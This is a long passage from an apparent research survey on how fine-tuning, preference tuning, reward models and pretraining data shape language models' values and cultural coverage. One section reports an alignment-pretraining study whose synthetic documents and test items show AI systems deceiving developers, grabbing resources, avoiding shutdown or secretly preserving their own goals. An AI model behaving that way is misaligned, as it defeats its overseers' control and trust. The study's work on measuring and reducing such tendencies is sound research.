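Bhatia and colleagues then tuned their SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs from each. They used DPO; proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm; and SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't use a frozen copy of the starting model and largely stops learning from a pair once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

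Standard preference tuning moved stances less than WildChat had, but they overstate this when they call the resulting drift minimal. In their table of results on UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, and PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20. SFT on Alpaca had moved support for immigration by only 0.15, and they count that as SFT setting a value. DPO changed no stance in the table by more than 0.13.

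Their explanation for the smaller effect is a narrow "value gap". For each preference pair, they had GPT-4o estimate the stance of the chosen and the rejected response, and measured the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{gap}=\sqrt{\sum_s\big(p_{\text{chosen}}(s)-p_{\text{rejected}}(s)\big)^2}$$

The gap between two responses is zero when they take the same stance and about 1.41 when one fully supports what the other fully opposes. The gap was very small for most pairs in both datasets, and the responses differed mainly in length, tone or style. This limits how much a developer can change a model's values by hiring judges from more countries. If both responses tell an Indonesian to set firmer boundaries with his brother, an Indonesian judge can only pick the better-worded one, and neither choice teaches the model to suggest a mediator.

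To test the explanation, the researchers made a dataset with a wide gap between paired responses. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. The researchers trained one set of models to prefer the supporting responses and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the change in the stance each run rewarded, for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

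| Method | Immigration: support / oppose | Abortion: support / oppose | Climate action: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 / +0.08 | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.05 / +0.04 |
| DPO | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.44 / +0.57 |
| SimPO | +0.15 / +0.02 | +0.43 / 0.00 | +0.24 / +0.02 |

So DPO can overturn the values SFT set when the gap is wide. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already leans toward, but only partly reverses that leaning when it trains for the opposite stance. Qwen-3 4B fits this description, since support for immigration rose by 0.56 in one run and opposition rose by 0.16 in the other. The Llama results on abortion and climate don't fit, because DPO moved the model further toward opposition than toward support.

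The ranking of the three methods is also uncertain. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. But when they started from the Alpaca version of the same Llama model, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policy by 0.54. Their table for Qwen-3 lists exactly the same magnitudes, presumably because of a copying error, so it can't count as a second case. They also set DPO's learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, 20 times higher than PPO's or SimPO's, so some of DPO's apparent strength may come from that setting.

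The measurement is doubtful for family and relationships, the topic closest to Barkin's example. When DPO rewarded defences of the traditional family, the Llama model's "oppose" score rose by 0.20, but its "support" score also rose by 0.18. This is probably because GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported "family and relationship values", and a defence of either traditional or non-traditional families could count as support.

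### When the tuning data contain both sides

Real tuning data mix the opinions of different groups. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied that mixture. They took multiple-choice questions from surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021, and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They generated 25 rewordings of each question in one half of the set for training, and kept the other half out of training.

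The researchers built eleven versions of each training set, with the share $p$ of answers from the first group rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, in five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method), SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture.

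If a model gives the first group's answer to $n_1$ questions and the second group's to $n_2$, its agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

and 0.5 means that it sides with each group equally often. The amplification score measures how far the model exceeds the imbalance in its data. It is $\text{Agr}(p)-p$ when $p$ is above one half and $p-\text{Agr}(p)$ when $p$ is below. Suppose that 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer to 90 questions and the Republican one to 10. Its agreement score is 0.9 and its amplification score is 0.2.

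On questions the training covered, the models amplified the imbalance on average in 44 of the 45 combinations of base model, pair of groups and training sequence. After SFT alone, the average amplification was 13 to 17 percentage points, out of a maximum of 25 that the scoring allows. Part of this comes from counting only a model's top answer. A model that learned to give the Democratic answer a 70% probability on every question would score as fully Democratic. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, amplification persisted but was smaller, and it dropped most for SFT. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their agreement scores followed the mixture closely.

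The models also shifted on questions the training had left out, but less. Averaged over the eleven mixtures, a model that matched its data exactly would be 27 points from equal agreement. The models were 30 to 37 points away on covered questions. On uncovered ones, they were 19 to 26 points away for party, about 20 for religion and only 9 to 14 for education. A plausible reason is that Americans' views on guns, taxes and abortion tend to go together by party, and the base models had already learned this in pretraining. A hundred Democratic answers would then be enough for a model to infer many others, while graduates' opinions would be harder to infer because they are less closely linked. If so, tuning generalised well only where the models had already learned from pretraining which opinions go together.

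An SFT dataset can even pass on a preference without mentioning it. Liu and colleagues had models with strong leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including one of grade-school maths, and then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models shifted toward their teachers' opinions whichever test set was used. Developers often use a stronger model to write their SFT data, as Alpaca's did, so their own models may pick up its values too.

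### Why SFT removes a preference that DPO keeps

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo preferences. They used SFT to make eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each copy again on every mixture. With a second round of SFT, all eleven reached equal agreement on mixtures between 40 and 60% Democratic. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they started, and bringing an extreme model back to the middle took a clear majority of opinions from the other side.

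The two training objectives account for the difference. Consider a question with two possible answers, and let $q$ be the share of training examples that favour the Republican one. If $P$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer, the average SFT loss is

$$-q\ln P-(1-q)\ln(1-P)$$

which is lowest at $P=q$ wherever the model started, so balanced data pull every model toward 50%.

With DPO, the starting point matters. Let $d$ be the amount by which the log-odds of the Republican answer have risen since DPO began. The average loss is then

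$$-q\ln\sigma(\beta d)-(1-q)\ln\sigma(-\beta d)$$

and its lowest point is at

$$d=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With balanced data, $q$ is one half and $d$ is zero, so the optimum is to leave the model unchanged. At $\beta=0.1$, the setting Liu and colleagues used, a model that gives the Democratic answer a 98% probability would need about 60% Republican examples to bring that probability down to 50%. A model that starts at 99.9% would need about 67%.

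This doesn't explain everything, because Liu and colleagues also ran SFT at a learning rate 40 times higher than DPO's. At a higher learning rate, DPO might have moved the partisan models further on one-sided data. On balanced data, nothing in the formula would move them.

GRPO, which reinforces the answers that score above average in a group of eight, has trouble with rare responses, as other reinforcement learning does. If a partisan model picks the other side's answer 1% of the time, 92% of its groups will not contain that answer. DPO tends to make the problem worse because it leaves a model with very high probability on the answers it already favors. When GRPO followed DPO, four to eight of the eleven partisan models, depending on the base model, could not reach equal agreement on any mixture.

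An early preference can still affect a model's answers after later training returns its agreement score to the middle. The researchers told each balanced model to ignore earlier instructions and give the answer of the group it agreed with slightly less. Models that had been balanced throughout two stages of training switched 58% of the relevant answers, while models that SFT had made partisan and a later stage had balanced switched only 5 to 7%. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore respond very differently to a user who pushes back.

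### What reward models inherit

The preferences discussed so far came from tuning. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences that were there before tuning. Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model to output scores, so the reward model may keep some of the original model's leanings whatever the human judges prefer.

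Their method, exhaustive token search, gives a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranks every token in the model's vocabulary by its score as a complete answer. The search therefore finds even high-scoring tokens that a model would rarely generate. In earlier work, they had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

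To see whether this was a general pattern, they had ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, score words from a list that psychologists had compiled. Some of the words express agency, or individual goals ("success", "skills"), and others express communion, or relationships ("friends", "love"). They used 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

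The difference had a Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the rankings followed a normal distribution, a random one from the higher group would be higher than a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is also relative, since both Gemma and Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens on average. Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

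The split seems to predate the reward models. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the base models. They also compared the instruction-tuned models token by token. Where one model gives a token probability $p_1$ and the other $p_2$, the log of their ratio acts as an implied reward, the one that would turn the first model into the second under the KL-penalised objective. To keep tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating, they weighted it by the average probability:

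$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\,\big(\ln p_2-\ln p_1\big)$$

In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

They then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference between the two models shrank until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the difference further, but making it small took roughly 100,000 pairs, more than the 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs that Bhatia and colleagues used. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the Llama one with the largest dataset. Another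 group's Gemma and Llama reward models also still differed from each other after more than 630,000 pairs, although that group had used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

These reward models all started from instruction-tuned models, so they could have inherited some of their preferences from the developers' SFT. But the base models show the same split, which makes pretraining the more likely source. It is less certain how much these preferences affect advice, since preferring "Freedom" to "Love" as a one-word answer is very different from having a view on whether to cut off a brother.

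### Quick changes and lasting tendencies

The finding that SFT can shift stances in a few hundred steps is compatible with a leaning surviving 100,000 preference comparisons. Bhatia's and Liu's groups measured positions on topics that their tuning data addressed, often directly. Christian's group measured a general leaning that few preference pairs would address, much as few pairs in UltraFeedback differ over immigration. On this reading, tuning determines a model's answers on topics where the tuning examples take a position, and earlier leanings determine its other answers. Liu and colleagues' results fit this reading, since stances shifted less on questions that the tuning data didn't cover.

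None of these studies followed a leaning from the base model through SFT to the finished assistant. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell what opinions their base models held, because the models chose the first option on at least 95% of the questions, regardless of its content.

For Barkin's friend, this suggests that a modest set of Indonesian examples about family disputes could change the advice on disputes like his. It would do less for questions the examples don't cover, such as whether to lend money to a cousin. Preference tuning could help if the pairs offered a real choice between setting boundaries and asking an uncle to mediate. But if the reward model inherited a leaning toward personal freedom, it might undervalue the uncle's mediation in cases its judges never saw.

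These findings all concern values that almost certainly appeared in the base models' pretraining data. Americans have argued online about immigration and abortion for decades, and any large corpus contains plenty about love and freedom. The questions that Liu and colleagues left uncovered in tuning were missing only from the tuning data, so the models could draw on years of American political writing to answer them. They would have no such text to draw on for an unwritten family rule about which aunt carries messages between two brothers.

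## Can later training supply what pretraining left out?

Nobody outside a commercial developer knows exactly what its corpus contains about Indonesian uncles, so it is hard to tell what tuning added and what it only brought out. Researchers can get around this by filtering a subject out of the corpus, training a model from scratch and then trying to teach it the subject. The experiments that follow did this, or something close to it, with talk about AI, a field of biology and toxic language, but none of them removed a culture. The results count against the strict claim, and they support the cost claim better for facts than for dispositions.

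### Taking AI out of the corpus

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models learn to behave badly from text about badly behaved AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the material about AI. For one model, they removed most of this material with a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The system does what its developers would want in one set of these documents, while in the other it deceives them, grabs resources or avoids being shut down. The documents resemble news articles, research papers, lectures or film plots.

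The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model has to design its own successor and can either follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The researchers showed the options in both orders, so a model that guesses or always picks the first option scores 50%.

They then put the models through the same SFT and DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that had matching synthetic documents. The last two columns differ in whether the instruction before the question calls the model "an AI assistant" or "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

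| AI material in the training text | Base model | After tuning, "AI assistant" | After tuning, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Most AI text removed | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned documents at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary, plus aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
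| Ordinary, plus aligned documents at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| Most AI text removed, plus aligned documents at the end | 2.8 | 14.5 | 12.4 |

"At the end" means in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. Half of those tokens are synthetic documents and half are repeated midtraining text. The synthetic documents make up less than 0.1% of everything the model trained on.

The last row comes closest to testing the strict claim. That model's corpus contained very little about AI, and training on half a billion tokens of new documents cut its rate of misaligned choices from 30.9% to 2.8%. The rate also fell from 21.7% to 1.5% on 1,503 further questions that were drawn from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

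The last two rows also bear on the claim that a thin corpus makes later teaching harder. If it did, the model trained without AI text should have ended up well behind the one trained with it, since both got the same late documents. It ended slightly behind in two columns and level in the third, and when neither model got those documents, it did better (11.9% against 15.2%). So the filter made no consistent difference. But ordinary text about AI often portrays it as a villain, and a corpus with more text on a subject doesn't necessarily contain more of the value one wants to teach.

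### How much the experiment shows

I don't think this cleanly refutes the strict claim, because the filter kept basic facts about AI, along with honesty and deference wherever they appear in writing about people. The model lacked the connection between those values and AI. It also learned from the late documents as plain text, through the same next-token training as the rest of the corpus, so strictly speaking this was a final stage of pretraining. SFT also uses next-token training, so the result is still relevant to tuning.

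The targeted documents also closely resembled the test. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction, one of which consisted of public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than the targeted documents. They suggest that most of the words in stories go to plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't generalize from a kind companion to a high-stakes dilemma. The targeted documents had little effect on the model's general personality. If the same holds for a culture, training on Indonesian novels may improve a model's family advice less than training on a plain account of how Indonesian families settle disputes.

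The baseline is weak too. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 44.7% of the time, not far from chance, and had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position, so some of that 44.7% is probably confusion. Under the same two instructions, two ordinary Olmo models of about the same size chose the misaligned option between 7.7% and 13.6% of the time, roughly as rarely as the models trained with aligned documents, so special documents are evidently not the only way to reach a low rate.

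The comparison was also unfair to tuning, because the safety examples used in tuning mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous help, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They also acknowledge that they used only English, trained each model once, left out reinforcement learning and tested only choices between two options. The last limit matters for advice, because Arif and colleagues found that models were better at recognising what follows from a value than at coming up with it.

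### What post-training wears away

The same table shows some forgetting. The model trained on ordinary text, with aligned documents added at the end, made misaligned choices 0.9% of the time as a base model and 14.4% after tuning. Tuning used about 4 billion tokens of general conversation, eight times the volume of the synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to the mismatch in the safety data. Most of the effect remained, since the model without the documents made misaligned choices 41.0% of the time.

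For one disposition in one small model, this partly answers the question about overwriting that Sahu and colleagues left open and gives the pipeline claim some support. Nobody trained the model to be deceptive, but training on other things was apparently enough to weaken the disposition somewhat. A developer who adds Indonesian family advice at the end of pretraining, then tunes on two million examples that hardly mention families, should expect to lose some of its effect too.

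Adding the misaligned documents at the end made the tuned model worse than the baseline, but adding them throughout, at about ten times the volume, unexpectedly made it better than the baseline (26.8% against 41.0%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in tuning, and cite an earlier experiment on toxic language.

### Why exposure might make tuning easier

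In that experiment, from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of Olmo-1B models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts rose from 0 to 25% across the series, in steps of five points. They expected the extra abuse to make the base models more toxic, which it did up to a share of 20%, but also to help the models represent toxicity as a distinct concept.

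Their reasoning starts from the idea that a network stores concepts as directions in its internal space. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If $v_i$ is a vector of length one pointing in the direction of concept $i$, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as one of them. Li and colleagues first trained a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions. In that network, entanglement would be 0.43 even if the directions were spread perfectly evenly. Features that were rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8 as the researchers added data.

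They then tried several ways to make the Olmo models less toxic. In the table, "steering" means shifting the model's internal activations in a less toxic direction while it generates text. An automatic rater scored the output's toxicity from 0 (least) to 100 (most).

| Treatment | Clean pretraining | 10% toxic pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
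| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model pretrained on toxic text started out more toxic than the clean one but ended up less toxic after every treatment. This fairly directly supports the cost claim, because the same DPO reduced toxicity by 22 points in the model with toxic pretraining and by under 3 in the clean one. The benefit shrank again at higher shares of 4chan. Toxic pretraining helped SFT much less than DPO, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, more so after toxic pretraining.

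Li and colleagues pushed models away from a concept, whereas cultural alignment usually means pushing them towards one. The mechanism ought to work in both directions, since a developer who wants more of a concept also needs the model to represent it separately from similar ones. If a model has seen so little text about deferring to elders that it barely distinguishes this from timidity, training it to defer might make it timid about everything. This is my tentative extrapolation from a result about forum abuse.

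### Facts come back slowly

The amount of later training needed to fill a gap is easier to see with facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about a sensitive area of biology out of pretraining, then trained the filtered models on text from that area to see if the knowledge would return. The gap persisted through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. When developers instead suppress knowledge after pretraining, a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to bring it back.

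The speed of recovery therefore helps show whether a model never learned something or learned it but doesn't use it by default. If a few hundred examples are enough to make a model treat *malu* as a social matter, it had probably already learned this in pretraining. If thousands of examples barely help, the material was probably missing.

Three hundred million tokens is about 3,000 long novels, which few small languages could supply on one subject. But O'Brien and colleagues call it a modest amount in absolute terms, and expect finding good text to be a bigger obstacle than computing time. The filtered models did well, though, when the prompt contained the relevant text, so they could use information they had not stored.

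An older experiment shows the difficulty with individual facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, thousands of short factual questions, 170 times each. They called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

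The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Further passes taught it the rest, but accuracy on other questions fell. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

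Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown and the model learns all of that half, the formula predicts a loss of about 4 percentage points. There was a smaller loss on types of question that the training had not included.

In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, training on facts a model didn't know seems to have taught it to give answers it had no basis for, which is roughly how they read the results too. When they trained the model on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on facts it had known very well fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. Repetition wasn't the cause, because 50 passes over well-known facts barely changed accuracy (98.7% to 98.4%). I doubt that the model had actually lost 40% of the facts it had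 known very well. When it was trained on a set that was half unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% with longer training. When the unknown answers in that set were replaced with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8% however long it was trained.

This result comes from one model and one kind of question, and 50 passes is a lot. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later describes another side effect, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant. An assistant tuned heavily on one region's customs might start recommending them to everyone.

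### From facts and dispositions to a family norm

Whether these findings apply to a culture depends on whether its norms are more like precise knowledge or propensities. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works differently for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, than for propensities such as toxicity, which can emerge without precise knowledge. This would explain why removing a field of science left a lasting gap, while other groups' removal of toxic text did not reliably make models safer.

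The norm in Barkin's example involves both a propensity, which is a leaning towards family harmony, and knowledge of how to act on it. Every large corpus includes people making peace with their brothers, so a developer could probably strengthen the leaning with little extra training, as Tice and colleagues did with aligned conduct. Knowing which relative may raise a grievance, and how to do it without shaming anyone, is closer to the facts that Gekhman and colleagues taught. I expect teaching it to take much more text and to go wrong in the same way. A model tuned on a modest set of examples might urge reconciliation in nearly every case and then make up the custom for achieving it. To an outsider, that advice would look better than what Barkin's friend got, but it could be worse.

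It is harder to tell why models fail with a moral concept such as *malu*. The chatbots that Barkin tried could define it but did not apply it. Li and colleagues' account would explain this if the models represent *malu* very similarly to English "shame", which appears in far more text. But the chatbots would behave the same way if they had learned the concept and a default kept them from using it. Only examining the models' internals or doing a short tuning run could distinguish the two explanations.

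A model will still answer questions on topics its training data barely cover, by drawing on other text. Tice and colleagues' filtered model had seen little about AI, but it chose the aligned option 69% of the time. It must have drawn on something else, presumably text about how people ought to behave, which happened to help. A model with nothing on Minangkabau family disputes will also answer, but the most closely related text it has in quantity is probably American advice about boundaries, which may not help.

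Cultural gaps differ from this case mainly in where the missing text can come from. Tice and colleagues had other language models write nearly 15 million documents, which worked because those models had plenty of material about AI to draw on. A model asked to write about a custom that few people have recorded would have the same gap as the model it was supposed to teach. People who know the custom would have to write the documents. At 1,000 tokens an hour, writing the 500 million tokens that Tice and colleagues added at the end would take 250 people working full-time for a year. A much smaller collection might be enough, since the models in their runs got close to their final scores early in midtraining, but the researchers did not test how small it could be.

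## How much of the world's cultures is in the data at each stage of training?

The amount of new writing a developer would have to commission depends on what existing corpora already contain. Nobody yet knows how many of their pages describe Minangkabau family life, but some developers publish the share of each language, and other researchers have counted places and cultural topics on the web. Sahu and colleagues used the same labels to tag samples from each main stage of training, and their counts are the main evidence for the pipeline claim.

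### Languages in the corpora

Meta's table of the languages in Llama 2's training data, which *MEXA* (2024) reproduces, is one of the few that a large developer has published. English makes up 89.7% of the text, 8.38% is "unknown", partly because it is code, and German comes next with 0.17%. The table omits languages below 0.005%, which *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) notes include Arabic and Hebrew. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that the data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, is 92.65% English, 0.03% Arabic and 0.01% Hindi.

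The web is much less English than that. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Developers created part of the difference. *Dolma* (2024) reports that for the first LLaMA, Meta used a classifier to remove non-English pages from its web crawl and included Wikipedia in only 20 languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script. Indonesian, which uses Latin script, was not included.

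Few developers of current models publish such a table. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) therefore estimates the language mix by having models generate random text and identifying its language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) puts multilingual text at 8% of Llama 3's data, while Barkin's figure is about 5%. Some of the most detailed recent figures are for encoders, which classify or search text instead of writing it. Two encoders, *MrBERT* (2026) and *ModernELECTRA* (2026), appear here beside the older models.

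| Model | English | Largest other language | A thinly covered language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 92.7% | French, 1.8% | Hindi, 0.01% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | German, 0.17% | Ukrainian, 0.07% |
| MrBERT | 67.4% | Spanish, 8.6% | Irish, 0.01% |
| ModernELECTRA, first stage | 47.5% | Russian, 4.7% | Yiddish, 0.05% |

The lower English shares don't mean that these corpora cover the world. All 35 human languages in MrBERT's table are European. ModernELECTRA has a wider range, and its developers flattened the differences between languages by giving each one other than English a share $w_i$ that grows with the square root of its available tokens $n_i$:

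$$w_i\propto\sqrt{n_i}$$

Under this rule, a language with 10,000 times as much text as another gets only 100 times the share. Russian's share is 94 times Yiddish's, so the amounts of available text probably differ by a factor of nearly 9,000. The rule increases how often a model is trained on Yiddish text, but not the range of subjects that text covers.

Developers of general-purpose models have a reason not to rebalance this far. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on an open trillion-parameter model, says that multilingual data make up 4% of the model's pretraining corpus, and that about half of that is in Romance languages. Its developers found that lower-quality text in some other languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could considerably lower the model's scores on English and Chinese tests.

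*Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss model, instead used 1,811 languages in the proportions in which they occur in FineWeb-2, a public collection of multilingual web text. It kept only the higher-quality pages for the 20 languages with the most text, but used everything for the others because they had too little text to discard any. That may preserve some of the informal family talk that quality filters remove, but it also lets in more junk.

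Machine translation can add a lot of text in a language without adding anything local. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) contains about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, and for many of the smaller European ones it is the largest open pretraining corpus. Every document is translated from the same sample of 155 million English pages.

### Places on the web

Most pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of over 300 billion web pages. It doesn't include pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media, and younger men wrote a disproportionate share of its text, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. It also lacks private conversations, such as a family settling a quarrel in a group chat. Digitised books don't make up for this. In the collection of old books and newspapers that *Common Corpus* (2025) describes, nearly all the named languages are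 European, and the Latin books contain about ten times as many tokens as the Portuguese books and newspapers.

Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to find out where web text comes from, in *FineWeb-CLaR*. They searched the addresses of 30.9 billion web pages for signs of a country, such as the ending ".id" for Indonesia, and could assign a place to only 25.6% of them. Among those pages, coverage differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. The gaps are far wider for particular languages in particular countries. They counted 1.33 billion English pages linked to the United Kingdom and 546 Chichewa pages linked to Malawi.

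The little text that is counted can also be poor. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 language-country pairs, and in 34% of them more than half of the pages came from a single website. In 83 pairs, every page came from one website, typically a multilingual portal or a "content farm" that publishes machine translations. A corpus can therefore list a language and a country but contain little text written by people there.

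Al Ghussin and colleagues also sorted the pages by cultural topic, and each of the 266 combinations of topic and region had at least 50 pages. This is weak evidence of coverage, since 50 pages is very little and the topic labels are unreliable. Two people who labelled 100 topics reached only fair agreement, and the automatic labels matched their consensus 22% of the time.

An earlier version of the same analysis found no adequate coverage of the Caribbean on any topic. It used a sample that had cut English text about fifty-fold, and much of the text about the Caribbean is in English. The gap disappeared when the researchers stopped using that sample. Sampling can evidently determine which cultures seem to be missing from a corpus, and the same problem affects Sahu and colleagues' audit.

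The English text itself skews American. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted uses of 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings and words. American forms made up between 73 and 87% of uses in each of six pretraining corpora. Across 21 post-training datasets, they made up 76% overall and 81% in the preference, reward and safety data. Spelling gives a rough idea of whose writing a model learns from, though it doesn't measure values. Schools and courts in India and Nigeria use mostly British conventions, so educated Indians and Nigerians probably wrote less of the English text than the number of English speakers there would suggest.

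### The Cohere Labs audit

Sahu and colleagues had Command A, one of Cohere's own models, tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets. It gave each item one label each for culture, subject and place. Items outside the pretraining data also got one for the task the user wanted done. A separate program identified the language. The culture labels included knowledge, preference, dynamics, bias, "no culture" and "general culture", which covers looser references such as the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees.

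| Dataset | Use | Items tagged | Share cultural | Cultural items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% | 559,000 |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 1.51 million | 12.1% | 182,000 |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 62,000 | 17.9% | 11,000 |
| OpenThoughts | Tuning for reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% | 800 |
| Aya | SFT, written by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68.0% | 91,000 |
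| PRISM | Preference tuning, from an international group of participants | 8,000 | 50.3% | 4,000 |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI models | 2.91 million | 23.9% | 696,000 |

Sahu and colleagues call the pattern in the first four rows a "culture funnel" that narrows consistently from one stage to the next. However, the shares don't fall at every step, because UltraFeedback's is higher than Dolci's. UltraFeedback has far fewer cultural items, but only because it is a much smaller dataset.

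Dolci has a lower cultural share than UltraFeedback because it contains more maths and code. These subjects make up half of Dolci's tagged items but only 9% of UltraFeedback's, and the tagger found culture in just 3.4% of Dolci's maths items and 0.1% of its code items. Without maths and code, the two sets would have nearly the same cultural share, about 21% in Dolci and 20% in UltraFeedback. In OpenThoughts, 89% of the items are maths.

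Maths and code explain less of the fall from CulturaX to Dolci. A dataset's cultural share $s$ is an average over subjects,

$$s=\sum_d w_d\,c_d$$

where $w_d$ is the fraction of items on subject $d$ and $c_d$ is the cultural share within that subject. Combining one dataset's mix of subjects with the other's rates shows how much each contributes.

| Mix of subjects from | Cultural rate within each subject from | Overall cultural share |
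|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | CulturaX | 65% |
| Dolci | CulturaX | 35% |
| CulturaX | Dolci | 26% |
| Dolci | Dolci | 12% |

The change in subjects accounts for 14 to 30 of the 53 points, depending on which factor changes first. The rest comes from lower rates within the same subject. In the social sciences, for example, the tagger found culture in 87% of CulturaX pages and 39% of Dolci prompts.

### Whole pages and short prompts

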